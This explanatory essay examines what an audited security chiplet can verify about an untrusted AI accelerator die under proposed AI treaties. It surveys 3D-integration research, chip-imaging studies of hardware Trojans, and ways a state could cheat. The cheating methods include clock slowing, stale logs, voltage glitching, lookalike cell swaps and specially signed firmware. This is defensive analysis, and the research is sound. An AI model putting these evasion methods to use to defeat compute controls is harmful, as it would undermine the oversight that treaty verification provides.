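# What an audited security chiplet can prove when the AI compute die beside it is not trusted

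## What is an audited security chiplet, and what would a treaty ask of it?

An audited security chiplet is a small chip that would sit inside an AI accelerator, beside the much larger chip that does the computing, and sign statements about what the accelerator has done. It is so far only a proposal, meant for agreements between states that do not trust each other. Both states would inspect the chiplet before relying on its signature, while the design of the larger chip would stay secret.

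The demand for such a device comes from proposed AI treaties. States that fear the most powerful AI systems might agree to limit how anyone trains them. Each would then want evidence that the others are keeping to the limit, without revealing its own work to rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that they rely heavily on controlling hardware. Four include verification mechanisms on the chip itself.

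### The parts of the package

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Data centres buy it as a package, a housing in which the manufacturer joins several dies. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a chiplet is a die made separately to be combined with others. The compute die does the arithmetic. In Nvidia's H100 it has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

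The compute die sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its working data. The die and the stacks are mounted on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging step.

The compute die's data connections differ greatly in capacity. For the H100, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives about 3 terabytes per second to HBM and 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's connection to other accelerators. It gives 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe, the standard connection to the host (the ordinary server processor that hands out the work) and onward to the wider network. Newer machines pack the parts more densely. One tray of Nvidia's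 NVL72 rack holds four accelerators, two host processors and four network cards, and the rack links 72 accelerators.

The security die would be another chiplet in this package, close to the compute die. It needs a modest processor, cryptographic circuits, a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and some storage. In the simplest arrangement, it is wired to the compute die, which executes the security die's commands, carries much of its traffic and reports the chip's state.

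### Keys, signatures and attestation

A root of trust is the component that every other security check in a machine depends on. When a device starts up, each layer of software can check the next before running it, but nothing checks the root of trust, because it comes first. If it is corrupt, the checks that follow are worthless.

The signing key is a secret number stored in the root of trust. Anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the signed message since. Someone therefore has to keep a list of which public key belongs to which device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors manufacturing should publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's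 secret key can fake that chip's location.

Attestation means using that key to sign a statement about the device's identity, software or state. A typical statement contains a serial number, a fingerprint of the firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) and a fresh random number from whoever requested it, which stops anyone from reusing an old statement.

### What the audit covers

The audit starts when the designers publish the design. Experts from both states then ask the reason for each design choice. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want this much detail because a planted weakness can be very hard to spot in a finished design. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a US random-number generation standard that many suspect the National Security Agency deliberately weakened. The designers could start from OpenTitan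 and Caliptra, which are existing open designs for roots of trust.

A clean design doesn't show what the factory made, so both sides would also watch production. Aarne and Petrie describe cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and machines that cannot produce any other design without an observer's authorisation. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished dies at randomly chosen sites. Sealed packaging would show whether anyone had opened a shipment on the way.

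Then inspectors would take a random sample, perhaps one finished device in 1,000, and image the silicon in detail to compare its circuits with the published design. If an attacker slips n altered dies into the output and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered die is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1/1,000, that chance is just under 10% for 100 altered dies, 63% for 1,000, and above 99% for 5,000.

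These odds are good against a state that needs thousands of altered dies to hide a large training run, but poor against one that needs only a single die, for instance to smuggle a powerful model out of a protected system. The formula also gives only the chance that the sample includes an altered die. Inspectors still have to notice the alteration, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most expensive imaging might cover only part of the sample.

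The firmware can still change after the audit. Petrie and Aarne would have the processor accept an update only if a set number of named parties (k out of n) have signed it, so that neither state could replace the audited code on its own. For states that cannot agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie sketch a fallback in which each bloc supplies its own security processor and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ.

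An audit like this is plausible only because the die is small. Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated processor can be simpler than a full accelerator and under less pressure to be fast, and that its owner can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. They estimate that designing one would take 10 to 40 person-years. They would also like the processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's successor to the H100. That would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power, which conflicts somewhat with keeping the die small. They add that less could be workable, and every reduction leaves less silicon to inspect.

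### Where the proposal comes from

The idea grew out of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a concept of the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. He imagined accelerators that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, without having to report to any authority. A later interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024), proposed putting a "secure processor" and the accelerator together in an enclosure that would disable the accelerator if anyone tried to break in.

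The interim report favoured putting the secure processor on a separate chip because outsiders could more easily audit and trust it than a block buried inside a closed accelerator, especially if they had little view of the design process or the supply chain. The main drawback it named was that someone could intercept accelerators before the factory adds the secure processor. A possible remedy is to pair the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not run without the secure processor.

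ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned three further reports, which came out in April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), drops part of Dalrymple's original vision as probably infeasible for early versions and puts more weight on verification, where a chip's owner chooses to send signed claims to someone else. It also renames the secure processor the "guarantee processor".

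This series mentions the chiplet only briefly. Petrie and Aarne list a standalone chiplet as one possible location for the guarantee processor, along with part of another die, a plug-in PCIe device, the memory stacks, the network card and the server's management module. For work by third parties, they prefer the network card, which others can modify without redesigning the accelerator. Hardware built into the accelerator would take longer. They estimate that such chips would displace older ones at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work starts.

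Ansari's more recent comparison weighs the enclosed guarantee processor against thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks scattered across the compute die, and against reusing the performance counters that accelerators already have. Ansari considers the guarantee processor easier to protect physically than the scattered blocks, and the existing counters the weakest of the three against a determined adversary. Ansari also thinks on-chip metering of computation still needs research and development.

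AI chips already include security features, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes those of the current and next generation as unlikely to be robust, and adds that the verifying state may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips. With a separate security die, the state no longer has to trust those companies for the security features, but the neighbouring compute die is no more trustworthy than before.

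### A valid signature on a wrong number

Suppose the inspected state, which operates the chips, declares that one accelerator spent June on light work. The verifying state asks how many operations the accelerator performed. The security die forwards the request to the compute die, which reads an internal counter and returns 3 × 10^20. The security die adds its serial number, the date and the verifying state's random number, then signs the message. The signature is valid, the firmware fingerprint matches the approved version, and the sampled dies from the same batch all passed inspection.

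In fact, the accelerator ran at full speed all month. At roughly 10^15 operations per second, thirty days of work comes to about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, nearly nine times the reported figure. The security die worked as designed, and its signature proves that a genuine, audited die received the number 3 × 10^20 and passed it on unchanged. Verifying the treaty, however, requires knowing what the compute die did, and the compute die was the only source of that information.

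Petrie and colleagues raised this difficulty in their 2024 work on flexHEG. If the accelerator's design is secret or too complicated to check, they wrote, "we may not be able to fully trust the data it reports". They proposed, at a minimum, routing the data that enters and leaves the accelerator through the secure processor, and relying on the secure processor's own count of clock cycles. How much such measures help depends on the claim and on which services the security die needs from the compute die to support it.

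The requirements for the chiplet also depend on what kind of cheating the treaty has to withstand. A covert adversary cheats only where it expects to escape notice, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. For verification, Petrie and Aarne treat states as covert adversaries, because a state that openly withdraws has already shown that it isn't complying. Even so, they imagine hundreds of specialists working on the deception, possibly with a hand in designing or manufacturing the hardware. If the chip is meant to enforce a rule in future, it also has to withstand overt adversaries, which could assign thousands of experts to disabling the mechanism. Signs of tampering that an inspector can find later may deter a covert adversary, but to stop an overt one, the chip would have to disable itself before the attack succeeds.

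### Seven sample claims

The proposals ask for many different assurances. The seven below cover a wide range of them, with round numbers for illustration.

1. Each registered chip exists and is in its declared country. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. For Scher and Thiergart, locating the chips is also the first step towards checking what they do.

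2. The chip stops working when its licence expires. A licence here is a signed permission with an end date. Petrie and colleagues (2025) consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since an owner can always block an incoming "stop" message but cannot forge a fresh permission. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes remote deactivation for cases where nobody can verify compliance.

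3. The chip runs approved firmware and clears its memory between jobs. The second half matters because a partly trained model left in memory would let the next job carry on from it, and two permitted jobs could then add up to a forbidden one. Petrie and Aarne begin their procedure for counting operations by switching each accelerator off for long enough to lose its stored data.

4. No cluster joins more than 1,000 chips. A limit on cluster size spares small users from explaining their work in detail, but it also requires a limit on the data that flows between the cluster and the outside world. For comparison, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower-linked H800s.

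5. No training run exceeds 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a cluster of 1,000 would need a little over three years to reach 10^26, while 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks. The cluster limit therefore supports this claim, as long as several small clusters cannot pool their results.

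6. The declared job ran as declared. The inspected state describes a computation (this code, on this data, producing this model) and the verifying state wants evidence that the chips carried it out. Ideally it would learn nothing else. Three of the eight proposals would have someone rerun declared work to check it, and four include cryptographic proofs of training.

7. No other job ran. Petrie and colleagues approach this through "compute accounting": the operator verifies every job, adds up the computation, and shows that the total matches the capacity of the data centre. Idle time has to appear in the sum too, with evidence that the chips really were idle.

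## In what ways does the security die depend on the compute die?

In the June example, the security die relied on the compute die for the count of operations. In the simplest arrangement, it would also rely on the compute die for a communication path out of the package, and perhaps for power and a clock signal. Anything the security die needs from the compute die is a dependency, and each dependency gives an untrusted compute die a way to interfere. A designer can remove some dependencies by adding parts to the security die, but no design can remove them all.

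Long before anyone raised this problem for AI treaties, US researchers studied a similar one for critical government systems. In *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration* (2010), Huffmire, Levin and colleagues asked whether a trusted die can provide useful security services when it sits on top of an untrustworthy processor. Commercial processors were fast, but most were made abroad and lacked security features. Trustworthy custom chips lagged so far behind that the Space Shuttle flew with slower components than those in a games console, and they were also expensive.

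The group, at the Naval Postgraduate School and two campuses of the University of California, proposed buying the fast processor, which they called the "computation plane", and bonding a second die to it, the "control plane". Vertical conductors, or posts, carry signals and power between the two. A trusted factory would make the control plane, if necessary on a much older and cheaper process. The processor would still have to work without a control plane, because most customers would never buy one.

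### The premise and the list of dependencies

Huffmire and colleagues apply a familiar rule of computer security, that a component can be trusted no more than the components it depends on, since any of those may fail at any time. This is why the innermost part of a secure operating system never calls on an application. They conclude that the designer must leave out any post through which the processor could send excess voltage, malformed requests or modifications into the control plane, and that the control plane should not request services from the processor or wait for it.

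They then go through the forms that a dependency can take, and all of them have counterparts in an AI package.

The security die depends on the compute die for off-chip communication if its only route out of the package runs through the compute die. The compute die can then read, alter or hold back every message. Encryption can keep the messages secret and signatures can reveal alterations, but neither can make the compute die pass a message on. A licence renewal or the verifying state's random number may therefore arrive late or never.

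Synchronising the two dies causes trouble because they have to agree on when each has finished. The security die can get stuck waiting for a response, or the compute die can disrupt their shared timing by slowing down. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how, when an Nvidia GPU starts up, the host's driver keeps reading a register until the GPU's own security processor has finished booting. Suppose a security die waited in the same way for a "ready" flag from the compute die. If the compute die never set the flag, the security die would keep waiting. If it set the flag early, the security die could fingerprint the firmware before the real firmware had loaded. Relying on the compute die's clock is worse. If the security die uses that clock to time a 30-day licence, running the clock at half speed stretches the licence to 60 days.

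A small security die may also need the compute die to do some of its computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its HBM would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, a heavy load for a small security processor. They mention that the accelerator could do the encryption itself, but then the keys would have to reach the compute die safely, and the protection would depend on how well that die guards them. Huffmire and colleagues suggest building the function into the control plane instead, or adding a small unit there to check the processor's results.

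The security die may also depend on the compute die for storage, because data too big for its own memory would naturally go into HBM, which it reaches through the compute die. Suppose the security die keeps a month's log there, encrypted and signed. The compute die can't forge an entry, but it can return last week's log in place of today's, and the security die won't notice unless it keeps a counter or a fingerprint of the latest log in its own memory. Reading the accelerator's working data has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to spoof memory reads that pass through several components.

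The security die depends on the compute die not to use up the resources they share, a problem known as contention. A compute die that saturates a shared PCIe link could delay the security die's daily report past its deadline, and the operator could blame a heavy workload. Version 3.0 of UCIe, an industry standard for links between chiplets, adds priority packets on a side channel (UCIe Consortium, 2025), but these help only if the dies that carry them actually give them priority.

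Huffmire and colleagues treat power mostly as an availability problem. If the control plane draws its power through the processor, the processor can switch it off. In an AI package, this could happen if the compute die's power management also sets the security die's voltage. Petrie and Aarne describe a worse attack, voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the supply at the exact moment a processor checks a firmware signature, so that the check wrongly passes. A compute die that controls the security die's voltage might be able to do the same from inside the package.

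The security die also depends on the compute die not to overheat it. The package may stay cool enough only while the compute die keeps to an expected level of activity, and exceeding that level could make the security die fail. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the security die would sit right beside a chip like that. Temperature sensors can shut the package down before heat damages it, but Huffmire and colleagues point out that the dependency remains, because the security die shuts down too. A shutdown could be acceptable under a treaty if the whole accelerator stops, but it is a real problem if heat disables the security die and the compute die keeps running.

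Several of these attacks only stop the security die from reporting. A treaty can count a missing report against the inspected state, although ordinary hardware faults would then cause disputes. An early "ready" flag, a stale log or a spoofed memory read is harder to handle, because the security die still signs a statement that looks normal.

### Five circuits for reaching into the processor

A control plane that only avoided dependencies could store keys and encrypt data, but it couldn't monitor or restrain the processor. The group defined five small circuits, which they call primitives, to make this possible. The examples in the last column apply them to an AI accelerator.

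| Primitive | Effect | Posts needed | Example on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Stops a signal inside the processor | 1 | Cut the clock to the arithmetic units when a licence expires |
| Tapping | Copies a signal to the control plane while the original continues | 2 | Count the instructions that reach the arithmetic units |
| Rerouting | Sends a signal to the control plane only | 3 | Make data bound for another accelerator pass an inspection first |
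| Inserting | Carries a signal from the control plane into the processor | 2 | Supply a trusted time or random number |
| Overriding | Blocks a signal and puts another in its place | 3 | Force a memory-clearing signal on between jobs |

The companion paper, *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration* (Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues, 2010), explains that the switches have to sit on the processor because a die stacked on top cannot physically cut the processor's wires. The control plane operates the switches through the posts. For the switches, the paper uses sleep transistors, which chip designers already include to turn off idle circuits and save power. Resistors hold the switches in their normal position when no control plane is present.

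As a demonstration, they designed a guard for the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that several programs share. One program can sometimes work out another's encryption key by observing which of its own entries the other has pushed out of the cache. The guard taps the address of each memory access and overrides the cache's write signal whenever a program would displace a protected entry. In simulation, the guard slowed the processor very little. Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues found in *A 3D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (2012) that 128 general-purpose sockets for posts would add only about 4.5% to the area of a very simple processor, and proportionally less to a big one.

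### Three arrangements for input and output

The control plane also has to exchange data with the outside world, and Huffmire and colleagues rank three ways of doing so. Separate connections for each die are ideal for security but could be expensive. Sending the processor's traffic through the control plane makes the processor depend on the control plane instead, but may slow that traffic if the control plane is made with an older process. Sending the control plane's traffic through the processor is the least desirable option. The simplest version of the AI security chiplet does this.

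For separate connections they suggest a test port, a serial cable, a few dedicated pins, or short-range radio and light. A security die that mostly sends signed statements would need little bandwidth. One radio link in their survey, from Sony, carried 11 gigabits per second over 14 millimetres, which is about a ninetieth of the H100's PCIe capacity but still far more than attestations require. Separate security chips are also not unusual in AI servers. In NVIDIA's attestation scheme, the board's management controller collects measurements from several of them, and each reports on itself and on the component it protects, such as a network switch.

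Putting the security die in the path of the compute die's traffic is much more demanding, because the security die would have to keep up with PCIe at least, and with NVLink or HBM to monitor all the traffic. Petrie and Aarne's interlock uses this arrangement. A faster link requires more circuitry in the security die, all of which the inspectors have to check.

### What the "definite yes" leaves out

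Huffmire and colleagues ask whether a control plane can be useful on an untrustworthy processor, and answer with a "definite yes". If the control plane protects itself and avoids dependencies, it can offer its own services, monitor the processor, and override it to enforce a policy.

The answer holds for the threats the paper considers, which are accidental flaws in the processor's hardware and malicious software running on it. The paper excludes hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry, and assumes that the processor can't reconfigure itself to change its behaviour. Its section on future work concedes that with compromised hardware, "it cannot be ensured that a given post implements its intended semantics". For example, a post that should carry the instruction count might connect to a second counter that runs slow, or a post that should stop the arithmetic units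 might connect to a switch that does nothing.

Testing the processor beforehand may not reveal a Trojan, because a Trojan can stay dormant until the tests are over, and finding an arbitrary modification generally takes a brute-force search. They conclude that adding a layer to a processor full of malicious circuitry cannot yet be expected to make the combination highly trustworthy. The 2012 report repeats this conclusion.

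The group had originally hoped their method could also detect and isolate hardware subversion, which *Trustworthy System Security through 3-D Integrated Hardware* (Huffmire, Valamehr and colleagues, 2008) listed among its uses. Bilzor (2011), also at the Naval Postgraduate School, made the most direct attempt in *3D Execution Monitor (3D-EM)*, designing a monitor die that follows a processor's control signals and flags any step the processor's design doesn't allow.

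Bilzor tested it only in simulation, on a small open-source processor called the ZPU. The monitor needed about 50 posts and a table of 112 permitted transitions between 23 internal states. It caught both deviations he reports planting, one of which was a forbidden jump between states. Neither deviation did anything malicious, and the monitor covers only Trojans that disturb the control of instructions. Bilzor worked out the table from the ZPU's published design, but a verifying state has no such design for the compute die. The simulated posts also delivered the true signals, whereas a dishonest manufacturer could change the signals that real posts deliver.

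A treaty has to cover the case that the 2010 analysis excludes. The buyer in that analysis owns the machine and wants it to behave. An inspected state that cheats also owns the machine, but wants it to misbehave undetected, and may have helped design or make it. The "yes" still has some value here. If only the compute die's firmware is dishonest, the hard-wired posts and switches still work as the drawings show, and the control plane remains effective. But to benefit from this, the verifying state would have to trust the compute die's silicon, and the audited die was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

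### From stacked dies to neighbouring dies

The security chiplet would sit beside the compute die on the interposer, so no posts would reach down into the compute die's circuitry. In 2010 Valamehr and colleagues compared stacking with the older approach, a separate security chip on the circuit board. The separate chip can reach only the signals that the processor's designer has brought out to the pins. It is also slow, with a connection 1 to 8 bytes wide at about 400 megahertz and a delay of more than 200 clock cycles. A stacked die could have a connection up to 128 bytes wide at over 2 gigahertz. In 2012 the group wrote that a separate chip can provide services such as encryption but cannot monitor or override the processor's internal signals.

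A neighbouring chiplet falls between these two. The interposer's fine wiring recovers much of the lost speed, but the chiplet can reach no further into the compute die than the chip on the circuit board could. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, raise the same objection to most current proposals for a root of trust on its own chiplet. Such a chiplet can observe only what the on-package network delivers to it, so a malicious chiplet can act unobserved. They add that the network might also contain a Trojan.

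When the two dies sit side by side, the security die can use the five primitives only with the compute die's cooperation. To tap a signal, it relies on the compute die to send a copy. To disable a circuit, it sends a command to stop. Rerouting, inserting and overriding work only if the compute die sends its data or accepts what comes back. UCIe 3.0 includes a fast shutdown signal that would deliver the stop command quickly, but the compute die's design determines what happens when it arrives. The exception is traffic that leaves the compute die anyway, for HBM, other accelerators or the host, which a component in its path can copy or block without the compute die's cooperation.

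A treaty would lose relatively little by giving up the stacked design. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, object that stacking needs extra circuitry inside the processor it is meant to monitor, and that it could fail if anyone involved in designing or making that processor alters the circuitry. They prefer to move the interfaces and security features into the interposer. Stacking is clearly better when the compute die's silicon can be trusted. When it can't, the security die in either layout depends on connections that the compute die's manufacturer controls.

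### Which dependencies a designer can remove

Another component could supply most items on the group's list just as well. The security die can have its own voltage regulator with a glitch detector, and Williams and colleagues describe packages that place regulators in separate chiplets or in the interposer. A few dedicated pins let the security die send data out without going through the compute die or contending for a shared link. Its own oscillator can keep time, and a little permanent memory can hold the keys, counters and fingerprints that expose a stale log. It can also sign and hash small amounts of data itself. Heat is harder to isolate in a crowded package, but a temperature sensor on the security die can at least detect the problem.

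These additions mean that inspectors have to check the regulator, the oscillator and the package wiring as well as the security die, although all of these are far simpler than a compute die. The dedicated pins also lead to a circuit board in the inspected state's data centre, where the operator can disconnect them. So even a design that keeps messages from passing through the compute die can't guarantee that they arrive.

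None of this would have changed the June example, which lacked information about the compute die's behaviour. The security die still depends on the compute die for this kind of information in three ways.

First, the security die depends on the compute die to carry out commands to stop, clear memory or refuse unapproved firmware, unless the security die also controls something that the compute die cannot run without.

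Truthful reports are the second. Operation counts, firmware fingerprints and the contents of memory all originate on the compute die or pass through it.

Third, the security die depends on the compute die for routing. The compute die controls which link carries which outgoing data, so a security die that inspects only PCIe traffic misses any data that leaves over NVLink.

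## Why does the compute die stay closed, and who could make it dishonest?

These three dependencies would matter much less if inspectors could examine the compute die as thoroughly as the security die. The companies and governments behind the compute die have good reasons to refuse. Even if they agreed, inspectors using current methods would struggle to examine a chip this large with features this small.

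### Trade secrets

An accelerator's design contains secrets from several companies. The designer owns the architecture and licenses ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. The foundry, which manufactures the chip, usually supplies the standard cells, small logic circuits that designers combine by the million. Anyone with the complete layout would have a head start in copying the chip.

Governments want to keep these designs secret too. The United States limits which AI chips may go to China. When NVIDIA expanded its export-compliance programme in November 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was working with Congress and the administration "to protect American technology". NVIDIA is therefore unlikely to show Chinese inspectors the layout of its newest chip.

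### What imaging can find

The best public measurements of chip inspection come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They tried to find small alterations in four chips by comparing microscope images with the design files. The chips were made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) process nodes, four generations of manufacturing in which a smaller number means finer features.

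The group couldn't alter finished chips, so one member changed the design files instead, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They ground and etched each chip, took several thousand electron-microscope images of its lowest layers, and had software compare every standard cell with the design.

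Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Puschner said the results were cause for "cautious optimism", and the group hoped that cleaner samples, better microscopes and machine learning would catch the remaining changes.

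A follow-up study partly confirmed that hope. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their method detected all the original changes on all four chips and raised fewer false alarms on three of them.

But the original changes were fairly easy to see, so Dorschel and colleagues also asked how well an attacker could do by choosing the replacement cells carefully. They compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, and scored each pair from 0 (no dots match) to 1 (all match). The average was about 0.5 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 on the older processes. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nm, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. In most of the closest pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs.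 When the group simulated swaps within the five 28 nm pairs that scored 1, the new method missed most of the swaps.

To show that such swaps could do harm, they prepared a layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, and replaced two cells in the 28 nm version. The processor then treated every program as having the highest level of permission, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the firmware checks. They did not manufacture this chip, but they had microscope images of nearly all the cells it would contain.

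This result also matters for the security die, because OpenTitan, one of the open designs it could be based on, uses an Ibex core. Dorschel and colleagues recommend the cheap remedy of leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. Two states that inspect a security die together can insist on this remedy. If the die doesn't need to handle very fast traffic, they can also have it made on an older process, where inspection works better.

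### How far this is from an AI chip

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips on versions of its 5 nm process and the newer Rubin chips on a 3 nm process. These processes are five and six generations beyond the one used for the finest chip in the Bochum tests. Node names no longer match any dimension on the chip, so transistor density is a better measure of the gap. Nvidia's largest 28 nm processor had 8 billion transistors on about 600 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion on about 814 square millimetres, roughly seven times the density.

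The die's size is as much of a problem as its density. If half of the H100's transistors are in standard cells of about ten transistors each, the die has 4 billion of these cells. At the Bochum group's false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to recheck more than a million harmless cells on every die. They might still miss a change in the wiring above the cells, because the group imaged only the lowest layers.

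X-ray imaging could avoid destroying the sample, but Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods so far either lack the resolution or need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In 2024, physicists at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used a synchrotron to image part of a commercial chip at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. Their sample was only a few micrometres wide, and covering an H100 would take tens of millions of such samples.

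AI is making image analysis faster. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes neural networks that look for Trojans in images of a chip's layout, and a system called SEM2GDS that turns microscope images back into a layout. Such tools need a lot of training data, and for the newest processes that data would have to come from companies that keep it secret. Better software should still greatly reduce the work of sorting false alarms, but it cannot distinguish two cells that look identical in the image. Inspectors need a different kind of image for those. Some microscopy can show how the factory has chemically treated the silicon, which would distinguish some of the lookalikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole die.

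A more basic problem is that the verifying state has no trusted design to compare the images with. Its inspectors could compare compute dies with one another and find any that differ from the rest, but an alteration present in every die would look normal. They could also try to reconstruct the circuit from the images and work out what billions of transistors are for. Getting the layout from the designer wouldn't solve the problem, because a Trojan the designer had added would appear in both the layout and the silicon.

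Both imaging studies avoid this problem by assuming that the original design is honest. Dorschel and colleagues also limit the attacker to swapping one standard cell for another, because they think "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. A state that controls both the designer and the foundry is close to being such an attacker.

### Why testing does not settle it

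Inspectors who instead tested the compute die by running it would miss a dormant Trojan unless they happened to set off its trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion numbers per second would take nearly 600 years. A trigger could also be a date or a long sequence of ordinary operations.

Dorschel and colleagues point out that their altered processor, which has no trigger, would be exposed as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A version that waited for a trigger would need significantly more altered cells, so inspectors would have more to find by imaging. Testing and imaging are therefore stronger together than either is alone, at least where inspectors have an honest design for comparison.

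### Three grades of dishonesty

A compute die can depart from its specification in ways that differ greatly in cost and timing. The mildest is a mistake that someone later learns to exploit. Altered or specially signed firmware is worse, and altered silicon is the hardest to arrange and to remove.

| Grade | Who can cause it | How late | How many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaw | Anyone who finds it, including the operator | At any time after the chip ships | Potentially every chip with the flaw |
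| Altered or specially signed firmware | Whoever controls the maker's signing key, or gets around the signature check | Hours before a violation | Any number, from one upwards |
| Altered silicon | Designers, their suppliers, anyone who can change the files on the way to the factory, or the foundry | Before the factory finishes the die | Usually every die from the same masks |

An inspected state could exploit a flaw in the die without the maker's help, and flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. Spectre and Meltdown, which let programs read data they should not have been able to access, were present in ordinary processors for years before researchers published them in 2018. The Clipper chip of 1993 is closer to the treaty problem. It encrypted phone calls but gave the US government a way to listen in. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could forge the data that gave the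 government access, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. An inspected state would similarly look for a way to keep using a genuine chip while defeating its controls.

The maker can fix some flaws with a firmware update, but flaws in the silicon may last as long as the chip does. A maker might also deliberately leave a flaw in, since it could later claim the flaw was a mistake.

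Firmware is more convenient for a cheat who has the maker's help. AI chips generally check the manufacturer's signature on important firmware before running it, so a special version with a valid signature would pass. The manufacturer can produce one, and so can a government that compels the manufacturer, a bribed employee with access to the key, or someone who steals the key. The operator could load it on a few thousand chips just before a forbidden training run and restore the normal version before inspectors arrive. In the flexHEG proposals, the "k out of n" rule for updates covers the security die's firmware, so the compute die's maker could still sign new firmware for the compute die alone.

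Altering silicon takes more planning. It could happen during design, through an employee, a compromised design tool or a circuit block from an outside supplier. Dorschel and colleagues describe how, after the designers have finished, one person with access to the files could also swap cells before production, and the factory would then make the altered chip by its normal procedure. The factory prints circuits through a set of masks, which work like stencils, so the change would usually appear in every die made with that set. Altering only a small batch may require separate masks.

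Nobody can remove the alteration from a finished die, so any die that inspectors keep is lasting evidence against the cheat. The cheat must also decide what to hide before knowing exactly what inspectors will ask. Chips made before anyone was negotiating a treaty are therefore unlikely to contain silicon designed to defeat it, though they could contain a more general backdoor. The advantage to the cheat of altering silicon is that the alteration survives a change of firmware. The grades can also work together, as in the Ibex example, where two altered cells would let an attacker get around the firmware checks.

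If a state only wants to hide a violation and has the maker's cooperation, special firmware is usually the better choice. It can be added later, affects only the chips that need it and leaves less evidence. If inspectors could be sure which firmware the compute die was running, the state would have to exploit a flaw or plan years ahead.

### Whose interest would a dishonest die serve?

A compute die that under-reports its work helps the operator, so its maker or firmware signer would build in that behaviour only if they sided with the operator. Without their help, the operator needs a flaw, a stolen key or an accomplice inside the company to make the die under-report. A maker opposed to the operator would have more reason to build in something that harms the operator.

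The inspected state may run chips designed by its own companies, as would happen if China inspected American data centres full of Nvidia chips or the United States inspected Chinese ones full of Huawei chips. The state could then use any of the three grades to hide a violation, because it can ask its companies for help and may be able to compel them. The verifying state has little protection except that many engineers would have to keep the secret. A special firmware version weakens even that protection, because fewer people need to know about it than about a change to the chip's design.

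The incentives reverse when the chips are designed in the verifying state. If China runs Nvidia chips and the United States is checking them, Nvidia's government has no reason to want Chinese violations hidden. US officials may also learn more about the design from Nvidia than they would from any audit. Nvidia's interests can differ from its government's, since it earns money from selling chips and might prefer weaker controls, but signing false firmware for a foreign customer would be a far more serious step.

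China, as the operator, would instead worry that the chips might send out information about its models, slow down during a crisis or stop working on a signal from abroad. Keeping them off outside networks would block most remote commands and leaks, but it would not stop a Trojan set to activate on a certain date. The audited security die gives China no assurance about any of this, because the harmful circuits or code would be in the compute die.

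A third country might design the chips for both sides. Neither state could then simply order the maker to cheat, and an operator who wanted help cheating would have to negotiate it across a border, which would involve more people who might reveal it. This is an improvement only if the third country is independent. If it relies on one of the two states for defence or trade, the other will treat its chips much like a rival's. Both states may also fear that the third country would spy on them for its own purposes.

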